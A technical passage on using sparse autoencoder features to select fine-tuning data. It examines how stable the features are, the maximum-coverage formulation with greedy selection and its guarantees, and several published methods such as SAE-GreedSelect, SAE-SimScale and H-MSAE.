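Any arbitrariness in the SAE also affects the coverage score. Training starts from random weights, which depend on a number called the seed. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained SAEs that differed only in their seed and paired each feature of one with a feature of the other. They counted a feature as shared if its encoder and decoder directions both matched it to the same partner, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 (identical directions have a similarity of 1, and perpendicular ones 0).

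Two SAEs with about 33,000 features each, trained on the small model Pythia-160M, shared only 42% of their features. Two with 131,000 features each, trained on Llama 3 8B, shared 30%. Paulo and Belrose then compared SAEs trained from nine random seeds on Pythia and found that about 35% of an SAE's features appeared in none of the other eight. Some of these unshared features were easy to interpret, including one that responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases.

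TopK SAEs overlapped less between runs than ReLU SAEs did, and large SAEs overlapped less than small ones. Developers favour large TopK SAEs for data selection, so a developer who looks for gaps with only one will probably miss some that a second run would have revealed.

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) report less worrying results in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*. They trained 96 TopK SAEs on GPT-2, each with 16,384 features, and measured how often each feature reappeared in the other runs. Their test is looser because it compares only decoder directions and lets several features match the same partner. About 52% of features were stable (reappearing in at least 95% of the other runs), and about 10% were unstable (reappearing in at most 5%).

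The unstable features mattered less to the model. When the researchers removed features from the SAE's reconstruction, GPT-2's next-token predictions worsened much less for unstable features than for stable ones, even when they removed four times as many unstable features. Unstable features also tended to respond to spelling and punctuation. The word "substring" occurred in 39% of their automatic descriptions, compared with 11% for stable features.

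This suggests that a good list of target features would exclude many of the unstable ones anyway. But unstable features are rarer, firing on 0.18% of tokens on average against 0.44% for stable ones, and coverage is supposed to be most useful for rare topics. A readable description doesn't guarantee that a feature is stable. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights, few features reappeared across seeds, yet the features' automatic descriptions could still score well.

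The amount of training data also matters. In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) compared SAEs trained on 5, 25 and 50 million tokens with a reference trained on 500 million. They kept the other settings fixed and used the same strict matching test as Paulo and Belrose. The table gives the share of features that matched the reference for two SAE designs on Gemma-2-2B. BatchTopK is a variant of TopK that applies the limit across a batch of tokens instead of to each token.

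| SAE design | 5 million tokens | 25 million | 50 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| BatchTopK | 2.2% | 16.9% | 28.9% |
| ReLU | 28.4% | 41.1% | 47.3% |

After 25 to 50 million tokens of training, both designs reconstructed the model's activity almost as well as the reference did. Good reconstruction is therefore weak evidence that an SAE's features have stabilized. Even a feature's closest match in the reference could respond to something different. For example, one feature of the 5-million-token SAE responded to medical topics such as cancer, while its closest match responded to mathematical expressions and code. The SAE in *Less is Enough* was trained on 113 million tokens, so more training data might have changed many of its features. However, the figures for Gemma may not apply to that SAE.

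### Broad features split or fall silent

Features also depend on the size of the SAE. A small SAE might have one feature for burglary where a larger one has separate features for robbing houses, banks and shops. Researchers call this feature splitting. A dataset with questions only about robbing houses would cover the small SAE's one burglary feature but only one of the larger SAE's three, so its coverage would fall without any change to the data.

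A related problem is absorption, in which a general feature fails to activate on some inputs because a more specific feature activates instead. Paulo and Belrose give the example of a feature for words that start with L, which may not activate on "lion" because the SAE has a separate feature for that word. Sparsity encourages this. Suppose the general and specific features have perpendicular directions of length 1. Representing "lion" with both takes a strength of 1 for each, or 2 in total. A single feature pointing halfway between them can represent the same vector with a strength of about 1.41, so the sparsity penalty falls while the reconstruction stays perfect. *A is for Absorption* (2024) proves this for features where one is a special case of the other.

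Absorption creates false gaps in coverage. If a general burglary feature is inactive whenever a more specific one fires, a dataset with hundreds of burglary questions might appear to lack the subject. A developer might then spend part of the budget on examples the dataset doesn't need.

In the one direct test, however, the size of the SAE made little difference to the trained model. Li, Wu and colleagues repeated their toxicity experiment with SAEs of 16,384, 65,536 and 131,072 features and got AUPRCs of 59.74, 62.60 and 62.67. Keeping 10, 20 or 40 active features per token gave scores from 61.6 to 62.9. The standard deviation of their main result is 4.4, so none of these differences is clearly more than chance.

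### The layer and the threshold

Yang, Nie and colleagues selected fine-tuning data with an SAE from either layer 31 or layer 29 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They tested the trained models on IFEval, which checks whether responses obey precise instructions such as using a keyword three times. The data selected with layer 31 gave better results at every dataset size. With 1,000 examples, the lowest of the four IFEval scores was 24.21 for layer 31 and 21.44 for layer 29. With 3,000 examples, the highest was 43.65 for layer 31 and 41.72 for layer 29.

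A difference of two or three points may be noise, though. On the same test, the layer-31 method with 1,000 Alpaca examples scores 26.80 in the main comparison and 24.21 in the comparison of SAEs, even though the method appears to be the same in both. This 2.6-point gap is about as large as the effect of changing the layer. Li, Wu and colleagues found that the middle layer beat a later one by 3.46 points on toxicity detection, so the two papers' results don't support a single best depth.

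Both groups found better options than counting every activation above zero. In Yang, Nie and colleagues' tests, accuracy tended to rise with the threshold, and a threshold of 10 was usually best. They compared thresholds on IFEval, the test they also used for their main results, so part of the benefit may come from tuning the threshold to that test.

Li, Wu and colleagues tried six activation thresholds from 0 to 4. Raising the threshold from 1 to 2 barely changed the number of missing features but increased AUPRC, which suggests that weak activations are often accidental and that requiring stronger ones gives better examples. At 4, so few target features remained that performance fell. Most of these methods use a threshold of 0, so they probably count some features as covered when the text barely expresses them.

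### Does selection need the right features?

Selecting data may only require an SAE to group similar examples and separate different ones, whether or not it finds the model's true features. Two SAEs could divide crime into different sets of features, and under both, the two-hundredth burglary question could still add little and the first question about exam cheating a lot. Paulo and Belrose describe an SAE's features as a "pragmatically useful decomposition" rather than a complete list of what the model uses. Gerasimov and colleagues found that unstable features together occupy much the same region of activation space in every run, even though each run divides that region differently.

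This defence works better for choosing among existing examples than for diagnosing gaps. A statement such as "this dataset lacks feature 17612" depends on the SAE having that feature, and another SAE may have no equivalent.

Still, the results seem to tolerate a fair amount of error in the list of features. Li, Wu and colleagues deliberately reversed 20% of the labels that marked features as relevant or irrelevant to toxicity. Of the features on either the original or the new list of missing features, only 67% were on both, but AUPRC fell only from 62.60 to 59.69. When they instead replaced 20% of the feature descriptions with those of other features chosen at random, AUPRC fell to 58.85, about the same as the best competing dataset.

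Replacing the whole SAE also did little harm. Yang, Nie and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 13B on Alpaca examples selected with either their own SAE for Llama or a public SAE for Google's Gemma. With 1,000 examples, the model scored 24.21 on the strictest IFEval measure using the Llama SAE's selection and 23.66 using the Gemma SAE's. With 3,000, the scores were 29.76 and 31.61. Neither SAE was trained on Llama 2 13B itself.

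Features from one model have also helped select training data for models from other families. Yang, Nie and colleagues used their Llama SAE to choose data for Gemma-2-9B. With 1,000 examples, the better of their two selection rules scored 25.88, against 21.26 for choosing the examples with the longest responses. On the smaller Llama 2 7B, the better rule scored slightly lower than choosing the longest responses, at 19.96 against 20.33.

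Swift and Psounis used features from Gemma 3 12B to choose 100 examples each for Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 3 8B. They rank features by prominence instead of measuring coverage, so their results are better evidence about transfer between models than about the coverage score. On AlpacaEval, where a language model compares responses with those of a reference model, their Qwen model won 13.66% of the time, against 12.00% for a random subset. Two other selection methods scored higher, at 14.77% and 15.60%. Their Llama model had the highest win rate of any method, but it was only 0.95%, or about three wins in the 300 questions they used, which is too few to support a ranking.

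The most extensive transfer test is in *Less is Enough*. Li, Wu and colleagues used Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to find missing features and write toxicity examples, then trained only the final classification layer of three models on those examples.

| Model | AUPRC before | AUPRC after |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 38.97 | 49.12 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 27.66 | 47.23 |
| Qwen2-7B-Instruct | 51.44 | 68.20 |

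They then tried every combination of the three models as the source of features, the generator of examples and the model to fine-tune. Qwen scored 1.60 to 5.13 points higher with Llama's features than with its own, depending on which model generated the examples. Llama gained most from Mistral's features.

Li, Wu and colleagues conclude that different model families share a common feature space. A simpler explanation is that varied toxic queries help any classifier, whichever model supplied the list of topics. Either way, a model's own features were not the best guide to which data would help it, so it is hard to interpret missing features as gaps in what the fine-tuned model itself has learned.

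## Choosing a subset that covers more features

Once an SAE has turned each example into a list of features, choosing the subset with the highest coverage becomes a standard problem that computer scientists call maximum coverage. Let $T_x$ be the set of target features that fire on example $x$, and let the budget be $B$ examples. The task is to find the subset $A$ of the pool that maximises

$$U(A) = \Big|\bigcup_{x \in A} T_x\Big| \quad \text{subject to} \quad |A| \le B$$

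$U(A)$ is the number of target features that fire somewhere in the subset. Dividing it by the total number of target features gives the coverage score, so the same subset maximises both.

How much an example adds depends on the rest of the subset, so scoring each example once and taking the top $B$ doesn't work. Testing every subset would take far too long. Li, Yu and colleagues chose 1,200 safety prompts from a pool of about 19,000, and the number of subsets of that size has more than 1,900 digits. Better algorithms can skip most subsets, but the problem is NP-hard (*Mathematical Programming in Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence*, 2026), so no known algorithm solves every case in a time that stays manageable as the pool grows.

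### Greedy selection and its guarantee

The usual approach is greedy selection, which builds the subset one example at a time. At each step, it counts the new features each remaining example would add and takes the example that adds the most. It stops after $B$ examples.

Greedy selection never undoes a choice, so it can cover fewer features than the best subset of the same size. Suppose we can select two examples from a pool of three, which activate features {1, 2, 3, 4}, {1, 2, 5} and {3, 4, 6}. Greedy selection starts with the first because it adds four features. Either of the others then adds only one more, for a total of five. The second and third examples together would have covered all six.

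The possible loss is limited because coverage has diminishing returns, a property that mathematicians call submodularity. Write $\Delta(x \mid A) = U(A \cup \{x\}) - U(A)$ for the number of features that $x$ would add to $A$. Submodularity means that

$$\Delta(x \mid A) \ge \Delta(x \mid A') \quad \text{whenever } A \subseteq A' \text{ and } x \notin A'$$

so an example never adds more to a larger subset than to a smaller one inside it. Dutta, Gharesifard and Smith (2026), in *Submodular Optimization with Applications to Decision and Control*, give a short proof for coverage. Any feature that $x$ adds to $A'$ is missing from $A'$, and so it must also be missing from $A$, which is part of $A'$. A question about hiding a phone in an exam might add 30 features to a set of burglary questions, but only five if the set already has other questions about cheating.

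This leads to a guarantee. Let $U^*$ be the coverage of the best possible subset of $B$ examples. At any step, adding all $B$ of those examples would close the gap between the current coverage and $U^*$. By diminishing returns, at least one of them must close $1/B$ of the gap or more by itself. Greedy selection takes the example with the largest gain, so it does at least as well. Each step therefore leaves at most $1 - 1/B$ of the gap, and after $B$ steps

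$$U^* - U(A_{\text{greedy}}) \;\le\; \Big(1 - \frac{1}{B}\Big)^{B} U^* \;\le\; \frac{1}{e}\,U^*$$

Greedy selection thus covers at least $1 - 1/e$ (about 63%) as many features as the best subset. For a subset of two, the guarantee is 75%, and greedy selection reaches 5/6 (83%) in the example above. *A Refined Analysis of Submodular Greedy* (2021) notes that no efficient algorithm can guarantee a fraction larger than $1 - 1/e$ for coverage problems in general, unless P = NP (every problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve).

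The guarantee requires an objective that is zero for an empty subset, never falls when the subset grows, and has diminishing returns. Coverage meets all three conditions, and so do concave objectives, which give partial credit for repeated features. The limit must also be on the number of examples, and each step must add the example with the largest gain.

The 63% guarantee is relative to the best subset of the same size, not to the full list of target features. If the best 1,000 examples in a pool cover 80% of the targets, a greedy selection of 1,000 is guaranteed to cover at least about 51%. It usually covers much more.

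A simple implementation is slow for large pools. Choosing 50,000 examples from the 939,000 in Tulu 3 would take about 46 billion calculations of $\Delta$. Diminishing returns make most of these calculations unnecessary. An example's gain never rises as the subset grows, so its old gain is an upper limit on its current one. Lazy greedy selection keeps the examples sorted by their old gains and recalculates only from the top of the list. If the top example's new gain is at least as large as the next one's old gain, no other example can have a larger gain.

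Cui and colleagues use a faster version that calculates gains for only a random sample of at most $(N/B)\ln(1/\varepsilon)$ candidates at each step, where $N$ is the size of the pool and $\varepsilon$ is a small number the researcher chooses. For Tulu 3 and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, that would be 44 candidates per step, or 2.2 million calculations in all. The guarantee falls to $1 - 1/e - \varepsilon$ on average, though Cui and colleagues don't assume it holds for their method, which also imposes length quotas.

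*IRDS* (2026), a method for choosing reinforcement-learning problems, calculates gains only for a shortlist of 1,024 candidates, which it renews after every 256 additions. In checks, the result was within 0.1% of exact greedy selection. The method maximises a measure that rises most when a new example's feature strengths form a different pattern from those already in the subset. This measure isn't a count of features, but it also has diminishing returns.

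### SAE-GreedSelect

Yang, Nie and colleagues proposed two simpler algorithms, SAE-GreedSelect for small subsets and SAE-SimScale for larger ones. They differ only in the test at step 3:

1. Sort the pool by the length of the instruction, longest first.
2. Start a pass with an empty record of covered features.
3. Go down the list and test each example against the record.
4. If the example passes, move it from the pool to the subset and add its features to the record.
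5. Stop as soon as the subset has $B$ examples.
6. If the list ends first, clear the record and start another pass over the examples that remain.

In SAE-GreedSelect, an example passes if it would add at least one feature to the record. With $C$ for the record, the condition is

$$|C \cup T_x| > |C|$$

Despite its name, SAE-GreedSelect takes the first example that adds any new feature, whereas textbook greedy selection takes the one that adds the most. For example, a pool might contain ten long instructions that each fire the same 49 features plus one unique feature, and ten shorter instructions that each fire 50 features found nowhere else. With a budget of ten, SAE-GreedSelect takes the ten longest instructions and covers 59 features, while textbook greedy selection covers 500. More extreme pools can make this ratio arbitrarily bad, so the $1 - 1/e$ guarantee doesn't apply. However, SAE-GreedSelect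 is fast because each pass tests each example only once.

Clearing the record lets SAE-GreedSelect keep selecting examples if its subset covers every feature before the budget is full. Yang, Nie and colleagues found that the #InsTag method couldn't select 5,000 examples from Alpaca because it ran out of examples with new tags. SAE-GreedSelect reaches a similar point at the end of its first pass. By then the subset covers every feature that fires anywhere in the pool, because the test would have accepted any example with an uncovered feature.

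The second pass ignores the first pass's coverage and selects more examples for the same features. After two complete passes, every feature fires on at least two selected examples, unless it fires on only one example in the pool. Rare features therefore get some repetition too, but the method doesn't limit how often common features fire.

If the budget runs out during the first pass, the algorithm never reaches the short instructions at the end of the list. The subset then consists of the longest instructions, except those that added no new features. An instruction needs only one new feature to be selected, so a small subset may differ little from one chosen by instruction length alone.

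### SAE-SimScale

SAE-SimScale uses a different test, which is meant to reject examples that are too similar to what the subset already has. As printed, it accepts an example if

$$\frac{|C \cap T_x|}{|C|} < \theta$$

where Yang, Nie and colleagues set $\theta$ to 0.8. The fraction is the share of the record's features that also fire on the new example. This works at the very start of a pass, when the record holds the features of only one or two examples. But the record keeps growing, while the overlap can never exceed the number of features that the new example fires.

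Once the record has 500 features, an example that fires 300 scores at most 300/500, or 0.6. It passes even if the record already contains all its features, so even an exact copy of an accepted example would pass. To be rejected, an example would have to share at least 400 features with the record, or 4,000 once the record has 5,000. So after the first few examples, the test probably rejects nothing, and the algorithm just takes the remaining examples in order of instruction length.

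In that case, SAE-SimScale should select almost the same data as the baseline Yang, Nie and colleagues tested, which takes the longest instructions. But with 1,000 Alpaca examples, models trained on the two selections had quite different scores on the strictest IFEval measure, 23.48 and 18.30. This suggests that the code used in the experiments differs from the printed algorithm.

A natural alternative is to divide by $|T_x|$, the number of features in the new example. If an example activates 300 features and the record has 270 of them, its score is 0.9 and the test rejects it. If the record has only 200, the score is 0.67 and the example passes. This version would keep working no matter how large the record became.

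A misprint is plausible, because the paper's first version, from February 2025, had errors in both tests. The SAE-GreedSelect test required the overlap between an example and the record to be larger than the record itself, which is impossible, and the inequality in the SAE-SimScale test pointed the wrong way. A later version corrected both but reported the same results, so the errors were presumably not in the code.

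The problem with the denominator is an inference from the pseudocode. Yang, Nie and colleagues promised to release their SAEs, and their paper links to training and evaluation code but not to selection code. Anyone who reuses SAE-SimScale should check the selection code if it becomes available, or at least count how many examples the test rejects.

### Why coverage favours long examples

These methods pick long examples partly because they sort by instruction length and partly because longer texts activate more features. Yang, Nie and colleagues found a correlation of 0.92 between length and feature count in the Alpaca data, which means that length accounts for about 85% of the variation in feature counts in a linear fit.

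Textbook greedy selection favors long examples even if the pool is in random order. It first picks the example with the most target features, which is likely to be one of the longest. It keeps favoring long examples in later steps because they usually have more features that the subset lacks.

Researchers disagree about whether this is a problem. Yang, Nie and colleagues think that long texts contain more for a model to learn, and they use the correlation to explain why training on the longest responses works well. But the correlation isn't enough to show this, since the feature count would rise with length even if the extra text taught the model nothing useful. For example, putting a long story about the weather before a question about burglary would activate many weather features. Counting only features on a target list reduces this effect but doesn't remove it, since some targets are only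 loosely relevant.

Li, Yu and colleagues regard the preference for length as a bias to correct. In safety data, jailbreaks tend to be long because they wrap a harmful request in a role or a story. Plain greedy selection would favour them over short, direct harmful questions. A model trained on the selected data might then handle direct questions worse, as Li, Yu and colleagues report for their own models.

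Swift and Psounis control for length differently, by fixing training sequences at 256 tokens for every selection method they compare. A method therefore can't do well just by giving the model more text, although it may still prefer examples that were originally long.

### Counting new features per word

Li, Yu and colleagues change the selection rule instead. At each step, they divide the number of new safety features by the number of words in the prompt and take the example with the highest result:

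$$x^{*} = \arg\max_{x} \frac{\Delta(x \mid A)}{\mathrm{words}(x)}$$

If two prompts tie, they take the one whose new features have the higher total safety score.

Two prompts from the first step illustrate the rule. A 17-word question about escaping the consequences of corporate fraud ranks 8th. It activates features for legal loopholes, financial misconduct and accountability, so nearly every word contributes. A 212-word prompt ranks 18,773rd, with the fewest new safety features per word in the pool. It describes a machine-learning project that is supposed to justify violent protests. Most of the text is background, and the request appears three times, so its safety features are mainly about violence. To tie with the shorter prompt, it would need about 12.5 times as many new features as that prompt has.

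Li, Yu and colleagues checked their 1,200 selected prompts against the separate list of safety features that a language model had chosen from written descriptions. The prompts covered 91.7% of that list, while a random subset of the same size covered 70.8%. Because the selection rule targeted a different list, this is a better test than measuring coverage of its own targets, though the two lists probably overlap.

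Dividing by length can introduce the opposite bias. Because neighbouring tokens share features, a prompt's feature count tends to grow more slowly than its word count. If a 10-word prompt activates 60 target features and a 200-word prompt activates 600, the short prompt has six per word and the long one has three. The rule picks the short prompt first, even though the long one would add ten times as many features. It can therefore select several short prompts that each cover a few unusual risks before a long prompt that covers many.

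### A budget of examples or a budget of words

Whether to divide by length depends on what the budget limits. Take a pool of four examples and a budget of two:

| Example | Features | Words | Features per word |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 200 | 0.02 |
| Q | 1, 2 | 20 | 0.10 |
| R | 3, 5 | 20 | 0.10 |
| S | 4, 6 | 25 | 0.08 |

Plain greedy selection takes P first because it adds four features. R and S would then add one each, and choosing R, the shorter one, brings the total to five features in 220 words. Per-word selection takes Q and R, which cover four features in 40 words. If the budget is two examples, plain greedy selection is better because it covers one more feature.

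If the budget is instead 220 words, with no limit on the number of examples, per-word selection still starts with Q and R but has room to add S. The three cover all six features in 65 words, while P and R use the entire budget and cover only five.

A budget of examples makes sense when each example takes about the same amount of work or computation. This is roughly true if an expert has to check every response, or if the training code pads every example to the same length. A budget of words, or preferably tokens, makes sense when computation is the main constraint and the code packs several short examples into each training sequence. Cui and colleagues point out that with packing, the number of training steps depends on the lengths of the selected examples.

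A token budget should include responses as well as prompts, because the model has to process both. The rule that Li, Yu and colleagues use counts only the words in the prompt, so a 17-word prompt with a 500-word answer counts as 17 words.

Their method also combines the per-word rule with a fixed budget of 1,200 examples, a combination that has no guarantee. The rule picks a one-word prompt that adds one feature over a 200-word prompt that adds 100, because the longer prompt adds only half a feature per word. In a pool with many prompts of both kinds, ten choices might cover 10 features when 1,000 were possible. Real pools are unlikely to be so extreme, but with a fixed number of examples, the best reason to use the per-word rule is to keep long prompts from dominating the subset, and this may reduce coverage.

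Even with a budget of words, the per-word rule can fail badly. Suppose the budget is 100 words, and the pool has a one-word prompt with one feature and a 100-word prompt with 90 features. The rule selects the one-word prompt first, and then the other no longer fits. The standard remedy is to compare the finished subset with the best single example that fits the budget and keep whichever covers more features.

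Dutta and colleagues give a guarantee that this combination achieves at least $\tfrac{1}{2}(1 - 1/e)$, or about 32%, of the best possible coverage. *Revisiting Modified Greedy Algorithm for Monotone Submodular Maximization with a Knapsack Constraint* (2020) raised the guarantee to 40.5%, and *A Refined Analysis of Submodular Greedy* cites a later proof that the exact value is between 42.7% and 46.2%.

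Fine-tuning datasets should rarely come near this worst case, because a single example uses only a tiny part of the budget. If no example exceeds 1% of the allowed words, the per-word rule alone covers at least $1 - e^{-0.99}$, or 62.8%, as many features as the best subset, by a version of the argument for $1 - 1/e$. Plain greedy selection has almost the same guarantee for a fixed number of examples.

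## Balancing how often features appear

A coverage score counts a feature as covered once a single example activates it, but a model may need several examples to learn from it. Zhang, Hulkund and colleagues (2026) illustrate this in *Mind the Tail*. They selected 10% of the 23,929 training photographs in NABirds and trained an image classifier on them to name each bird's category. One feature of their SAE responds to human hands and fires on 160 of the training photographs. A random subset included 20 of these, from 20 categories, while the researchers' subset included 60, from 50 categories.

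Both subsets cover the hand feature, so it counts equally toward their coverage scores. But on test photographs with hands, the classifier was right 28.6% of the time after training on the random subset and 51.4% after training on the other. The size of the effect is uncertain because the subsets also differ in many other ways and the test may have been small: the percentages would fit 10 and 18 correct answers out of 35. The likely explanation is that hands don't indicate a bird's species, and a classifier that has seen them with 50 kinds of bird is less likely to associate them with only a few.

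Fine-tuning a language model raises the same problem. With 50,000 examples and batches of 128, each example contributes to only one of the 391 updates in a pass through the data, and that update averages its gradient with those of 127 others. If only one example covers a topic, the model may learn little about it.

### Why rarity alone is a poor guide

One remedy is to favour examples with rare features, but this can go too far. Zhang and colleagues tested a selector that ranks photographs only by how rare their features are. It increased the share of rare features 8.2-fold, yet the classifier did worse than with random photographs:

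| Rule for selecting 10% of NABirds | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Rarity alone | 33.1% |
| Random | 35.6% |
| Less credit for each repeat of a feature | 37.9% |
| The same, plus local support | 42.9% |

A feature can be rare because few examples cover a useful topic, or because a few examples are odd. A garbled conversation, for instance, might activate features that no other example in the pool activates, and selecting by rarity alone would rank it near the top.

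Local support is meant to separate the two cases. An image gets extra credit if other images have it among their nearest neighbours, and the credit goes to the features of those other images:

$$\tilde{x}_i[c] = x_i[c] + \beta \sum_{t:\, i \in \mathcal{N}(t)} a_{ti}\, x_t[c]$$

Here $x_i[c]$ is the activation of feature $c$ on image $i$, $\mathcal{N}(t)$ is the set of image $t$'s nearest neighbours, and $a_{ti}$ measures the similarity between images $t$ and $i$. An isolated image is not among any other image's nearest neighbours, so it gets no extra credit. Local support accounts for 5.0 of the 7.3 points by which the full method beats random selection.

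The best weight $\beta$ was 0.05 for bird species and 2 for general images. Zhang and colleagues used the best value for each kind of dataset in their main comparison, so part of the method's advantage may come from tuning.

### Less credit for each repeat

The third rule in the table replaces the yes-or-no test of coverage with a concave function, one that rises more slowly as its input grows. Let $A_f$ be the total activation of feature $f$ over the selected examples. The objective is then

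$$F(S) = \sum_f \phi(A_f)$$

Suppose $\phi$ is the square root. One more unit of activation adds $\sqrt{1} - \sqrt{0} = 1$ for a feature that is absent from the subset, but only $\sqrt{101} - \sqrt{100} \approx 0.05$ for a feature already at 100. Repeats still count, but an absent feature is worth 20 times as much. Other functions discount repeats more or less steeply:

| Credit for total activation $A$ | Gain from one more unit at $A = 0$ | Gain at $A = 100$ |
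|---|---|---|
| Coverage (1 if $A > 0$) | 1 | 0 |
| $\log(1 + A)$ | 0.69 | 0.01 |
| $\sqrt{A}$ | 1 | 0.05 |
| $A^{0.85}$ | 1 | 0.43 |
| $A$ | 1 | 1 |

Zhang and colleagues use the logarithm, and the guarantee for greedy selection still applies. The last function in the table does not favor variety, because the hundredth burglary question adds as much to the total as the first.

### H-MSAE

Cui and colleagues use the fourth function, $A^{0.85}$, in H-MSAE, a method that also considers quality, length and how broad each feature is. They start with the Tulu 3 pool and drop conversations longer than 22,500 characters, which leaves 929,647.

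**Nested dictionaries.** A Matryoshka SAE, named after the Russian dolls, splits each conversation's 4,096-entry embedding into features at three levels of detail. Its first 1,024 features must reconstruct the embedding by themselves, then the first 4,096 must, and then all 16,384. The training loss adds up the three errors:

$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{\ell=1}^{3} \alpha_\ell \,\big\lVert e - W_{\mathrm{dec}}^{(\ell)}\, z^{(1:D_\ell)} \big\rVert_2^2$$

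where $e$ is the embedding, $D_\ell$ is the number of features available at level $\ell$, and $\alpha_\ell$ is the weight of that level. With only 1,024 features to work with, the first level has to capture broad patterns, and the later levels can add detail.

**Parent links.** H-MSAE links each detailed feature to broader ones that tend to fire on the same conversations. If $S_f$ is the set of conversations on which feature $f$ fires, its containment in a broader feature $p$ is

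$$\mathrm{cont}(f, p) = \frac{|S_f \cap S_p|}{|S_f|}$$

Suppose a feature for burgling houses fires on 100 conversations. Of those, a broad feature for crime fires on 95 and a broad feature for buildings fires on 75, so their containments are 0.95 and 0.75. Each feature can have up to four parents from the next broader level, and a softmax with a temperature of 0.1 turns their containments into weights that add up to 1. If these are the only two parents, crime gets a weight of 0.88 and buildings gets 0.12.

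When the burglary feature activates, part of its activation passes up to its parents, with a decay factor of 0.5 per level. An activation of 2 adds 0.88 to crime and 0.12 to buildings. After hundreds of burglary questions, the crime feature has a high total, so a first question about shoplifting gets full credit for its own detailed feature but little for crime. A first question about beekeeping would get more credit because its broad feature also has a near-zero total.

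Containment doesn't correct for how common the parent is. A feature that fires on 90% of all conversations would have a containment of about 0.9 for most detailed features, even unrelated ones.

**Quality weights.** Each example's activations count in proportion to

$$\omega_i = \left(\frac{q_i}{\bar{q}}\right)^{0.5}$$

where $q_i$ is its quality score and $\bar{q}$ is the pool's average. The scores come from the model that Liu and colleagues trained to rate responses. An example with twice the average quality counts 1.41 times as much as an average one, and an example with half the average counts 0.71 times as much. The full objective is

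$$F(S) = \sum_{\ell=1}^{3} \lambda_\ell \sum_{f \in \mathcal{F}_\ell} \phi\Big(\sum_{i \in S} \omega_i\, \tilde{z}_{if}\Big)$$

where $\mathcal{F}_\ell$ contains the features that first appear at level $\ell$, $\lambda_\ell$ is the weight of that level, and $\tilde{z}_{if}$ is the activation after the parent links have passed it up. Because the quality weight sits inside $\phi$, a poor example earns less credit but also uses up less of a feature's value, which leaves room for a better example of the same topic.

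**Length quotas.** The quality model tends to rate short conversations higher. To offset this, Cui and colleagues sort the pool by length, divide it into 40 bins of equal size, and give each bin a quota proportional to its average length. A bin of conversations averaging 4,000 characters gets four times as many places as one averaging 1,000.

The quotas add up to 50,000, the number of examples to select, so every bin must fill its quota. This fixes the subset's length distribution in advance, and the objective only determines which examples fill each bin. The quotas also make the selected examples longer on average than those in the pool, which more than cancels the quality model's bias.

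At each step, the algorithm randomly samples up to 43 candidates from bins that still have room and selects greedily among them. Selecting 50,000 examples took 29 seconds. The whole process took 7 hours and 22 minutes, nearly all of it spent computing embeddings and quality scores. MIG, which balances topic tags instead of SAE features, took 36.5 hours, mostly because a language model had to tag the entire pool.

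The exponent of 0.85 discounts repeats only mildly. Another unit of activation counts 21% as much for a feature with a total activation of 10,000 as for an absent feature. This may be one reason why the selected subset was only slightly more varied than a random one. Cui and colleagues measured variety by effective rank, which is roughly the number of independent directions in which the embeddings spread. It was 158 for their subset and 156 for a random one. Average quality rose much more, from 3.85 to 4.99 on the quality model's six-level scale.

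### What the H-MSAE theorem covers

Cui and colleagues also derive a formula for how much a subset $S$ of $B$ examples should improve a model:

$$\mathbb{E}[\text{improvement}] = C_B + \lambda_Q\, Q(S) + \lambda_D\, D(S) + o(\eta^2)$$

$Q(S)$ is the average quality, $D(S)$ measures how widely the examples' gradients (the directions in which they push the model's parameters) spread out, and $\eta$ is the step size. Both coefficients are non-negative, so quality and diversity each help.

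But the theorem is about gradients, and it does not show that covering more SAE features spreads the gradients more widely. Cui and colleagues acknowledge that it motivates the method but does not guarantee anything about the coverage objective. The theorem also describes only one small training step and assumes that every example's gradient is equally well aligned with the target task. That assumption rules out irrelevant examples, and avoiding those is a large part of data selection.

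The coefficients also fit the method poorly. In the proof, they are

$$\lambda_Q = \frac{\eta^2 \nu}{2B}, \qquad \lambda_D = \frac{\eta^2 \chi (B-1)}{2B}$$

where $\nu$ and $\chi$ do not depend on the subset. As $B$ grows, $\lambda_Q$ shrinks towards zero while $\lambda_D$ barely changes. The reason is that the theorem defines low quality as random noise in the gradient, which averages out over many examples. Taken literally, it implies that quality hardly matters in a subset of 50,000, but H-MSAE's benchmark scores fell when Cui and colleagues removed the quality weights. Poor examples probably teach consistent bad habits, which don't average out.

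### Are the features or the objective responsible?

A method like this could work because of its objective, with the SAE adding little. Zhang and colleagues tested this by keeping their objective but replacing the SAE features with the dense vectors that the SAE takes as input. On NABirds, the best results came from using SAE features for the coverage part of the objective. On Waterbirds, where the background is a misleading clue to the type of bird, using SAE features for local support made a larger difference than using them for coverage.

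They suggest that SAE features work better because they separate images more clearly. SAE features tend to have distinct peaks, whereas the entries of the dense vectors vary smoothly around an average, with no natural threshold for counting a pattern as present.

Jing and colleagues found a similar advantage for language models with their reinforcement-learning method, SAERL. To select mathematics problems, they compute each one's gradient, take the strongest first and skip any that closely resemble one already selected. They also keep problems a small model always fails, which produce no gradient because every attempt earns the same reward. The trained model averaged 52.4% on six benchmarks with gradients expressed in SAE features, 50.8% with ordinary gradients and 49.5% without selection.

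Simply balancing groups of examples can explain part of such gains. In Waterbirds, most photographs of waterbirds have a water background, and a classifier that relies on this fails on the exceptions. These exceptions made up 4.0% of a random 10% subset and 18.8% of Zhang and colleagues' subset. Accuracy on the hardest group of photographs was 52.3% with the random subset and 68.6% with theirs. It was 63.7% when they drew photographs at random but kept the number from each group the same as in their subset. The mix of groups therefore accounted for about 70% of the improvement, and it can be reproduced without an SAE if the groups are already labelled.

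### Balance during training

A developer can also change the balance as training proceeds. In *Rethinking Representativeness and Diversity in Dynamic Data Selection*, Zhou, Hua and colleagues (2026) choose a new subset for each pass through the data, favouring examples with common features early on and rare features later. To avoid choosing the same examples every time, they subtract $\lambda \log(1 + u)$ from an example's score, where $u$ is the number of times they have used it. They report that, on four image datasets and one text dataset, this method matched or exceeded the accuracy of training on the full dataset and was more than twice as fast.

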